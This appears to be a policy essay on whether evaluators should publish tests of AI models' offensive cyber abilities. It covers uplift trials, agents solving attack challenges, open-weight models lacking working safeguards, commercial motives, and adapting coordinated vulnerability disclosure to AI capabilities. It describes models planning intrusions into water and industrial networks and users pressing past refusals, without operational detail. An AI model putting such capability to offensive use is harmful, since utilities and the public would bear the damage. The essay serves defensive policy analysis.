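Dragos chose to name the models' developers and explain that Claude had identified the link to the plant without being told to look for one. Criminals already inside a company's office network could learn from this that a model may find valuable targets they would have missed. But utilities also got the warning quickly, because WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, published a summary the next day in its bulletin *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026).

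There is little direct evidence that attackers act on evaluation reports. Dragos traced the Monterrey tools to publicly available hacking techniques. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA mention public information about the controllers, known flaws and open-source software. Neither account names an evaluation report as a source. This is only weak evidence that attackers ignore such reports, because an investigator who recovers a script usually cannot tell what its author had read. Both accounts do suggest that attackers already have plenty of public material to use.

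### What attackers lack

Attackers do not take up every capability that researchers warn about. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. Language models can write such messages cheaply and well, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, possibly because writing the messages had never been the hard part. If so, a published score for writing them would have helped criminals very little. How much a published score for industrial attacks would help attackers likewise depends on what is holding them back.

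In 2025, many would-be attackers lacked basic skill, and an AI chatbot did not make up for it. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure this in a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical backgrounds, were given cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. The challenges formed three chains, each representing an attack from beginning to end.

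The uplift in completing a whole chain was mostly not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think that they got a mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on from the models. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either.

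The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, divided further by skill, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Safeguards also held the participants back. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-ups. The results might have differed with an open-weight model without working safeguards.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a benchmark named after slang for novices who rely on other people's hacking tools, also found modest uplift in a smaller experiment. In it, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight types of task, and those who had AI-written code got nearly one step further on average.

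The RAND trial's results were out of date within months. Its human participants had spent up to eight hours on the challenges, using chatbots from August 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, on the same challenges, using two Claude 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

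This second study tested the agent, not people using it, so it provides no new figure for human uplift. The target systems were also undefended. But if an agent can do the whole task, success depends much less on the user's skill and more on which agent they choose. In 2025, telling a novice which chatbot had scored best would have made little difference. By April 2026, a novice who knew that a particular product could solve such challenges already had much of what they needed.

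Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made on the same target. They worry that attackers could do this on systems that defenders have only partly cleaned up. An attacker's model might be able to use a published log in a similar way, which is a reason to be careful with run records.

Attackers lack the organisation needed for the largest attacks. GovAI, which researches AI governance, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that causing $100 billion in economic damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a power grid has caused.

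GovAI considered two kinds of attack, one that physically damages critical equipment and one that starts a cascading blackout and prevents operators from restoring power. It found no single technical problem that an AI model could solve to make either attack possible. The main constraint seems to be the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. A criminal group does not gain that ability by reading that a model produced working plans in 93% of attempts. The most powerful states may already have it, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them from using it outside a conflict. A published score is unlikely to change that.

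GovAI's finding is reassuring about a national catastrophe but much less so about smaller attacks. GovAI says that a $10 billion attack appears qualitatively easier. Cutting off one town's water is easier still, because it needs neither hundreds of targets nor much coordination. AI agents might also supply some of the capacity that attackers now lack, so the finding may not hold permanently. At Zero Energy's median price, a hundred runs would cost only $16,800, though attacks on a hundred real networks would be harder.

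### How long secrecy helps

Withholding a result protects people only until attackers can get the same information or ability another way. For a model's general capability, an important deadline is the release of an equivalent open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two Chinese models, estimates a lag of four to seven months.

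AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model to an earlier closed model that performed as well, then comparing their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a few longer cyber ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older, but on the 32-step corporate range it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it was released.

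AISI's estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on exploiting known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the best open-weight model so far but well behind the leading American ones, which suggests that the hardest work may take open-weight models longer. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work.

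Withholding a score does not slow this process, because developers can improve open-weight models without reading anyone's evaluation. Suppose an evaluator finds in January that a new closed model can plan attacks on water plants. If AISI's estimate holds for this kind of task, an equivalent open-weight model will arrive between May and August, whether or not the evaluator publishes. Secrecy might keep some attackers from realising what the model can do, but utilities would also lose months in which they could prepare.

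Once the model is available, attackers can test it cheaply. AISI put the cost of a long range attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models they matched. Ten attempts with each of the two open-weight models would cost less than $500. An attacker would still need a suitable practice target, and these are harder to find for industrial networks than for office ones. Withholding a ranking of models for industrial planning might therefore stay useful somewhat longer. Withholding an elicitation method might too, because people who download a model do not automatically get the prompts and tools that evaluators used.

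A specific flaw is different because downloading a model does not reveal it. Someone still has to look in the right product and find it, which can take decades, as with the OpenBSD flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years. Keeping a flaw secret remains useful until defenders fix it or an attacker finds it independently. Better models may help attackers find it sooner, since a flaw that only a frontier model can find in January may be within reach of an open-weight model by August.

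Even a few months' delay helps protect an industrial controller. A utility that cannot replace the device for two years will still be exposed for most of that time, but within six months the manufacturer may be able to write a patch, and the utility can at least disconnect the controller from the internet.

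## What do defenders and the public gain from publication?

An operator can use those months to prepare only if it knows it has a reason to, which a published result can provide. Publication also lets outsiders check the evaluators' work and informs legislators and customers of risks they might otherwise never hear about. Most of these benefits come from the headline result, the model's identity and the test conditions, which generally help attackers less than prompts, logs or unpatched flaws do.

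### Warnings to defenders

The NCSC published its advice alongside AISI's Zero Energy results in December 2026. According to Help Net Security, the agency's Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

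Much of the advice is about reducing what an intruder can exploit. Organisations should disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, keep track of the remaining ones and their owners, and put them behind an identity check or a company VPN. They should also patch quickly, retire old systems that they can't patch or monitor, use passkeys instead of passwords where possible, and protect administrators' accounts. The owner of such an old system should assume, while it is still connected to the internet, that someone may already have broken in.

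The rest of the advice is for when an intruder gets through. Organisations should monitor their networks continuously, plan how to isolate affected systems while keeping essential services running, keep tested backups and rehearse their response. Zero Energy had no security team, so the result is not evidence that these measures fail. Haigh's reminder that the test did not show models beating a capable team is useful to defenders too, because a company that took the result as proof that defence was hopeless might stop paying for it.

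Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh acknowledged none of the advice was new but said it had become urgent. A security manager who has asked for three years to replace an old server already knows it is a risk, but a government test may help her get the money this year.

All of this advice follows from the headline result and the test conditions. AISI also named the two Astra models, so anyone can look up when OpenAI released them. Haigh combined the release dates with AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind, and predicted that open models with comparable cyber abilities would probably arrive during 2027. Utilities can use that estimate to plan their budgets.

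Run records can also help defenders, even when they are only summarized. Booz Allen reported that a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely, and a plant engineer can check for that setting without seeing any of the model's commands. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, said in Big Technology's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps* that AI attackers clicked on decoys such as fake login details 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert human testers. If that is right, decoys are a simple way to catch an AI intruder. But Horizon3 sponsored the interview, so the figures need independent confirmation.

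There is little evidence that operators act on such warnings, and no published study appears to have followed a group of utilities to see what they changed after an AI evaluation. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* cites a May 2024 report from the US Environmental Protection Agency that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements, and that some had never changed default passwords. Federal agencies had already issued a joint warning after intruders used a default password to reach a controller at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. The 70% figure combines inspections from before and after that warning, so it can't show how many utilities responded. It does show how much basic work remained, and publishing another alarming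 evaluation result won't give a utility with no IT staff the means to do that work.

Officials have responded more visibly. In April 2026, UK ministers sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites AISI's finding that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The ministers asked companies to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a scheme that covers simple weaknesses such as outdated software and missing backups, and to sign up for the NCSC's early warnings. Comparing the number of new certificates before and after the letter would give some idea of whether companies followed the advice.

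### Checking the result

Readers can find mistakes in an evaluation only if they know how the evaluators arrived at the score. For example, AISI published how many Zero Energy runs each Astra model made, so readers can see how much the phrase "every completed run" leaves out. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one more short. If readers count the interrupted run as a failure, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded 92% of the time. They can also use a standard 95% confidence interval to calculate that 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

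Readers can use the published times and costs to check news coverage in a similar way. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its title from the fastest run, which cost about $50, but also gives the much higher median time and cost. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* gives only the fastest run. Readers who see both sets of figures can tell that five hours was the fastest of 12 attempts.

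Publishing test conditions lets readers judge how realistic an evaluation is. AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy. Without this disclosure, readers would have credited the models with getting past outward-facing machines that the models never had to attack. According to Mathur, AISI plans to correct the error and test models both from outside the network and from inside it. Mathur also calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", a description that Infosecurity Magazine applies to AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones. Readers who know what protections Zero Energy had can spot the mix-up.

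Elicitation is harder for outsiders to check, but published computing budgets help. On The Last Ones, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per run, while the much older GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got at most 10 million. More computing raises scores, so comparing the final results would exaggerate the progress between those models. Because AISI published the budgets, readers can make a fairer comparison at 10 million tokens.

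People who already use a model can compare claims about it with their own experience if they know which model the claims describe. In Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026), early users said that the new models weren't radically more capable than previous ones, but that their speed and ability to produce working demonstrations of attacks made a real difference.

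A correct score can still leave experts disagreeing about the danger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to make such disagreements easier to locate. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, including one that disrupts infrastructure. Each model combines four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful one. In its simplest form, the expected yearly damage is

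number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI models with particular scores on two public benchmarks. Finally, they ran simulations to combine the uncertain estimates into a range.

Suppose two experts agree that 20 groups will each attempt five attacks a year, and that each successful attack will cause $10 million of damage. One thinks 2% of attacks will succeed and expects $20 million of damage a year. The other thinks 10% will succeed and expects $100 million. If they publish these numbers instead of just the words "moderate" and "severe", they can see that they disagree only about the probability of success and look for evidence on that.

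Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one of the nine risk models, both before and after a discussion. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates of uplift varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. These estimates of uplift were often lower than the human experts'. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk.

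Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because some of the inputs are little better than educated guesses. But publishing those guesses makes them easier to improve. Similarly, if evaluators publish their test conditions, a critic can point out which one is unrealistic, and evaluators can change it in the next test. Repeating the whole experiment also requires the test materials, but evaluators can share those with a second laboratory without publishing them.

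### Informing legislators and customers

Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that policymakers had been relatively unaware of where AI cyber capabilities were heading. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that the newest models should not have been a surprise, because they followed a long-standing trend. For instance, researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%.

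The developers who belong to the Forum may prefer legislators to see steady progress instead of a sudden danger. Because the scores are public, legislators can check Meserole's account against them and compare it with AISI's. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found in its first trends report that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. By April 2026, the UK government was citing four months. Both accounts may be right, since Meserole's example concerns software engineering and AISI's concerns cyber tasks, but a legislator who had seen only one of them would have no reason to question it.

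Publication also lets people outside government use a finding. According to TRT Haber, the prime minister received AISI's Zero Energy results before he said publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. AISI published the results the next day. If it had not, the government could have used the test to argue for a policy while Parliament had no way to examine the test.

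Customers need some of the same facts. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working with more than 35 technology and cybersecurity services to build its models into their products, and is starting a pilot programme to train state and local governments' cyber defenders to use the models. A city that buys one of these products should know what the model inside it could do if its safeguards failed, so it needs the evaluation's main result, the name of the model tested and the state of the safeguards during the test.

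Other sources of information may become less useful. Attack Surface AI's *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that developers can see what attackers ask their models to do, but not when the attackers run open-weight models on their own computers. Attackers may also get better at hiding signs of AI use from investigators. If this happens, published evaluations will make up a larger share of what the public knows, and the public will lose more whenever an evaluator withholds one.

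### What Frenos's anonymity cost

Frenos had some reason to withhold the names of the ten models it tested, since naming the best could have saved attackers the work of finding it. Booz Allen also withheld names, and AISI used pseudonyms in some of its early reports. But without the names, buyers can't use Frenos's ranking. A utility that wants AI to help plan tests of its own defences should prefer a model that succeeds in 93% of attempts to one that succeeds in 18%, and it can't identify either from Frenos's results.

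Developers could not publicly answer Frenos's results either. After AISI named OpenAI's models, OpenAI replied, according to TRT Haber, that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access. Readers can weigh that reply against AISI's reasons for testing without safeguards. A developer whose model did badly in Frenos's test might have objected that the model had refused the tasks, or that Frenos had used an old version. Frenos could have shared its results with the developers privately so they could fix problems, but the public would still not have heard their replies.

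Other evaluators have chosen to name models. CyberScoop reports that XBOW, which also sells security testing, named several smaller or cheaper models that perform strongly at hacking tasks, including the open-weight GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) named a model whose developer was about to release its weights, so defenders could find out what they would face once anyone could download it.

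News accounts of the Frenos study show another drawback, since they agree on the percentages but not on which kinds of model they belong to. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, in *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, and three outlets already mentioned described the models as follows.

| Outlet | Models that scored about 90% | Models that scored 18–32% | Explanation of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
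| Key4biz | Three of the six frontier models | The other three frontier models | None |
| Yeni Şafak | Three top commercial models | Not separately mentioned | Differences in safeguards between commercial and open-weight models |
| Infobae | Three of the ten models | The three frontier models | None |
| Yeniçağ | Three of the ten models | The three most advanced models | None |

These accounts would lead readers to different conclusions. Infobae's account suggests that some less advanced models plan attacks better than the most advanced ones, so a government that tested only the most advanced would miss the danger. Yeni Şafak's suggests that the best commercial models plan attacks well and that safeguards explain why open-weight models do not. In Key4biz's account, frontier models vary enormously, so a government would have to test each one.

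Key4biz is probably right, since its account is the most detailed and its six frontier and four open-weight models add up to ten. A report on the Turkish site Haberler, *10 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü kritik altyapı saldırılarında yüzde 90 başarılı oldu*, suggests how the confusion may have arisen. Its summary calls the low scorers the three most advanced models, but its main text says only that the researchers counted them among the most advanced. If the models had been named, any reporter could have settled the matter in minutes, and could have looked up each model's age and published safeguards to start explaining the gaps.

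### Alarming results and commercial motives

Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial networks. In May 2026, five months before its study, it launched a free one-day "Mythos Readiness Assessment" for infrastructure operators (Frenos, 2026). The assessment builds a digital copy of the customer's network, finds the routes an attacker could take and ranks them. Frenos said in the announcement that operators should not wait for the next budget cycle. A study finding that AI models are good at planning routes through industrial networks helps Frenos market such a service.

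AI developers have a similar motive, because a model that is dangerous in an attacker's hands sounds powerful to customers. Attack Surface AI notes that, after Anthropic announced the flaws Mythos had found, observers debated the company's motives and whether smaller models could have found the same flaws. Antani complains of "hype and fearmongering" about AI hacking, but he also has something to sell, and he told Big Technology that this was a great time for security leaders to ask for budget.

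Companies that profit from concern about AI attacks have a motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false. Discarding all their results would be a mistake, because it would leave very little evidence about industrial systems. Frenos, Booz Allen and Forescout are all security businesses. AISI sells nothing, but its hardest published range contains no industrial equipment.

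Withholding evaluations would not remove the commercial interests either. Security companies could still describe frightening results in private sales meetings, where no independent expert would hear them. Developers would still choose which findings to share with governments, and they also have reasons to hide results that might bring regulation or scare off customers.

A company with a stake in its findings can make them less alarming by disclosing its methods. When Forescout announced that AI had helped it adapt an attack to a different industrial controller, it also disclosed, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, that its researchers had contributed a great deal, that the final stage of development had cost more than $500 in model use, and that an attempt to go further had permanently disabled the controller. Forescout concluded that criminals would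 probably find easier methods more attractive. TechRadar accepted this for criminals but, because Forescout had published the cost, could point out that $500 is a trivial sum for a state.

Disclosing interests is easier still and doesn't help attackers. An evaluator can state what it sells, who paid for the test, and whether it does business with any of the developers. Meserole told Congress that industry supports the Forum and named its six member companies, so his audience could take that into account. For a study like Frenos's, readers would also want to know whether the company chose the tasks before seeing any results, and whether it left out any models or failed attempts.

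Some companies may be unable or unwilling to publish enough for anyone to check their results. They could ask an independent laboratory to confirm the results privately before announcing them. If they won't do that either, it is probably better to announce nothing, because an unverifiable percentage can encourage attackers without giving utilities a sound basis for spending money.

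## Do the rules for disclosing software flaws fit AI capabilities?

Security researchers have argued for decades over when to publish a software flaw, and most now follow some form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately before publishing it. Evaluators could follow much the same process when they discover that an AI model can attack water plants. The rules suit some evaluation findings very well, but they depend on somebody being able to fix the problem.

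### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a brand of pump controller. She reports it privately to the manufacturer, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. They confirm the flaw and work out which products it affects. The researcher and the manufacturer then agree on an embargo, a period in which they share the finding only with chosen recipients while the manufacturer writes a patch. When the patch is ready or the embargo runs out, they publish the finding so that owners of the controller know what to install and why.

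A researcher who gets no answer, or who finds the same flaw in several companies' products, can ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest. According to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, published by CERT/CC, staff there try to verify each report, and may turn down a valid one because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept a report, they contact the vendor and start planning a public notice. Before publishing the notice, they show a draft to the vendor, the reporter and companies that build the vendor's software into their own products.

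Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes software flaws 45 days after they are first reported, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It may also warn some people before the public, including operators of critical infrastructure that it believes is at risk.

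Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tightened its disclosure rule in November 2026. Vendors used to get 90 days to write a patch. If they met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days for users to install the patch before publishing the details. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has dropped the extra 30 days. The 90-day limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

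Anthropic announced a similar change three days later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that, from January 2027, vendors will get 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws found by Anthropic's models, and 45 days for the rest. OpenAI had chosen a more lenient policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which left timelines open-ended by default, though the company reserved the right to publish when it saw a public interest in doing so.

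Google and Anthropic both shortened their deadlines because AI makes it likelier that someone else will find a flaw during the embargo. Such rediscovery used to be fairly rare. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of about 200 unknown flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of them in a year. Anthropic says it sees rediscovery more often as models improve. In a discussion among open-source developers hosted by Openwall (2026), one contributor said that criminals can use the same models as well-meaning researchers to find the same bugs.

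### Full disclosure and secrecy

Disclosure deadlines began as a compromise between vendors, who preferred to keep flaws quiet, and supporters of full disclosure. In the 1990s, those supporters wanted to publish flaws at once, often with working attack code, because they thought vendors would otherwise ignore the flaws. When CERT/CC announced its deadline in 2000, Government Technology quoted Cooper, who ran a security mailing list, as saying that many people believed CERT had been telling only the vendors. SecurityFocus, at the other extreme, would post attack code while still trying to reach the vendor.

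Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) set out the economic case for a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a vendor decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs more, but customers may suffer losses for as long as the flaw stays open. Because the vendor bears only part of those losses, it tends to take longer than would be best for everyone. If *t* is the day the patch comes out and *T* is the day of publication, a simplified version is

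vendor's cost = C(t) + λ × L(t, T)

cost to society = C(t) + L(t, T)

where C is the cost of developing the patch, L is the customers' expected loss, and λ is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, which is less than 1. A body such as CERT/CC can't choose *t*, but it can choose *T*. Since attacks become more likely after publication, an early *T* makes it expensive for the vendor to be late.

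For example, suppose a vendor can finish a patch in 30 days for $500,000 or in 120 days for $200,000. Customers lose an expected $5,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $20,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a fifth of these losses. Without a deadline, the vendor chooses the slower patch, which saves it $300,000 and adds $90,000 to its share of the losses. The total cost to society is then $800,000. If the researcher is going to publish the flaw on day 30, the slower patch would add $360,000 to the vendor's share, so the vendor chooses the faster one and the total falls to $650,000. Publishing immediately would also lead the vendor to finish by day 30, but the total would be $1.1 million.

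A deadline helps only if somebody can act on it in time, so the result changes if the vendor cannot finish the patch in less than 120 days at any price. Publishing on day 30 then adds $1.35 million to customers' losses without speeding up the patch.

There is reasonable evidence that vendors patch flaws faster once they are public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues compared vendors' behaviour before and after publication, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus (*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, 2010). Once a flaw became public, the chance of its vendor releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

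Attackers also respond to disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that finders published in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks, but the attacks came earlier and reached more of the potential targets. The effect was stronger when many flaws were coming out at once, perhaps because defenders were busy.

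Even a patch reveals information about the flaw it fixes, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. Comparing versions took some skill in 2006, but Project Zero now assumes that attackers can use AI to do it almost immediately, so it no longer waits 30 days after a patch to publish the details.

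All three studies used data from the 2000s, before most computers installed updates automatically, so their exact numbers may not hold today. But they support the main idea behind a deadline, that publication pushes vendors to act but also helps attackers, so it should wait until the vendor has had a fair chance to fix the flaw.

### Project Basecamp

Deadlines work less well for industrial systems, where patching is slow and some weaknesses have no patch. In January 2012, the security firm Digital Bond presented Project Basecamp, in which volunteer researchers had tested industrial controllers from General Electric, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and other manufacturers. They found hidden accounts, poor password protection and devices that accepted important commands from anyone who could connect to them. They published the flaws without first giving the manufacturers time to fix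 them, and Digital Bond released attack modules for Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit.

Dale Peterson, who ran Digital Bond, argued that manufacturers already knew about many of the weaknesses and had chosen not to fix them. If so, they would have learned nothing new from a private report. He also wanted utilities to see how easily an attacker could take over their equipment. Critics objected that the releases helped attackers while utilities would be stuck with the same controllers for years.

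Both sides had a point, because private reports do little good when a manufacturer does not intend to act, and public pressure works slowly when the remedy is to redesign a product and replace it in thousands of plants. In 2022, the security firm Forescout published *OT:ICEFALL*, which described 56 weaknesses in products from ten manufacturers and attributed them to a decade of equipment that was insecure by design. Basecamp may have sped up some improvements, but it did not end the problem.

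Arora, Telang and Xu also considered customers who can protect themselves without a patch. If some customers can do this, an earlier deadline can be justified, but it can leave the others worse off. A large electricity company might read about a weakness and put its controllers behind a firewall within a week, while a town's water utility with no IT staff would still be exposed when attackers read the same disclosure.

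Some current disclosure policies allow for slow patching. Anthropic says it will agree a timeline with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure. Project Zero sometimes gives extra time for hardware flaws, but otherwise its deadlines apply to everyone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys says that monthly patching will now be too slow to keep up with disclosure. A water plant may be unable to patch even monthly.

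### How a capability differs from a flaw

The manufacturer of a pump controller is responsible for flaws in it and can usually write a fix. Once customers have installed the patch, most of the reason for keeping the flaw secret disappears. If an evaluator finds that an AI model can plan attacks on water plants, it is much less clear who should fix what, or when the secrecy should end.

The model's developer is the closest equivalent to an owner. It can train the model to refuse, monitor for misuse, restrict access or, before release, delay the launch. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. If an evaluator privately reports a dangerous capability before release, this is quite close to ordinary disclosure, because the developer can still act before anyone outside has the model.

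After release, the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but the ability remains in the model. Other developers' models may have the same ability. Three models did well in Frenos's study, so a warning to one developer might have left others uninformed. If a model is open-weight, people keep the copies they have already downloaded, whatever the developer does next.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) suggests that researchers should not openly publish a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, and should test it only in isolation. This advice concerns the model's release, where secrecy can help most.

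The people at risk are also harder to warn privately. A manufacturer may know who bought its controllers, but a general ability to plan attacks affects every utility at once. The United States alone has around 50,000 community water systems, and a secret shared with all of them would soon leak. Even embargoes among a few software developers can fail. In October 2026, according to Willison (2026), a leak in the coordinated disclosure process left attack code for two serious flaws in the programming language PHP circulating the night before the patches came out.

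An evaluator could withhold its findings for a fixed period instead of waiting for a fix. But if open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as AISI's estimate suggests, a 90-day embargo could use up between 40% and 75% of the time utilities have to prepare, and only a few utilities would be told anything during it. The embargo might be worthwhile if it gave a developer time to repair a safeguard, but there is little point in making utilities wait when nobody is working on a patch.

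### What carries over

Parts of the disclosure system are useful even when there is no patch. For example, someone who finds a dangerous capability needs to know whom to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A researcher with an alarming result about a model from one of the other 82% might not know whether the company wanted to hear about it.

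Deadlines are useful too, though for a slightly different reason. A developer that has a month before an evaluator publishes can check the result, correct mistakes and strengthen its safeguards. The deadline also prevents the developer from delaying publication indefinitely by promising a better safeguard. A month or so is probably enough, since the developer doesn't have to wait for thousands of plants to install a fix.

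Evaluators could adopt a limited version of CERT/CC's practice of warning infrastructure sites early. An evaluator can tell a national cybersecurity agency and the industry's information-sharing bodies about its findings a few days before publication, so that advice for utilities is ready by then.

Project Zero has tried another way to warn the public without revealing the details. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would tell the public about a new flaw within roughly a week of reporting it to the vendor. The notice would name the vendor, the product and the date the deadline would expire, but would not describe the flaw. Evaluators could similarly announce early that a model can plan certain attacks and share the technical details only with the developer.

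People who report in good faith also need protection. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers who find ways around a model's safeguards still have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer. A researcher who fears a lawsuit or a closed account may say nothing, or may publish anonymously without telling the developer first.

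### A reporting system for capabilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues tried to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI capabilities that could endanger public safety. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and proposed a system with three roles.

Finders report evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. Finders include developers, the outside evaluators they hire, independent researchers and government testers. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes those to defenders, who act on them. For a cyber capability, defenders would include the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), the agencies responsible for each type of infrastructure, and the AI companies themselves. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before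 the capability becomes public.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary developer that discovers, partway through training, that its new model is much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the results alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to look for flaws in infrastructure so that owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

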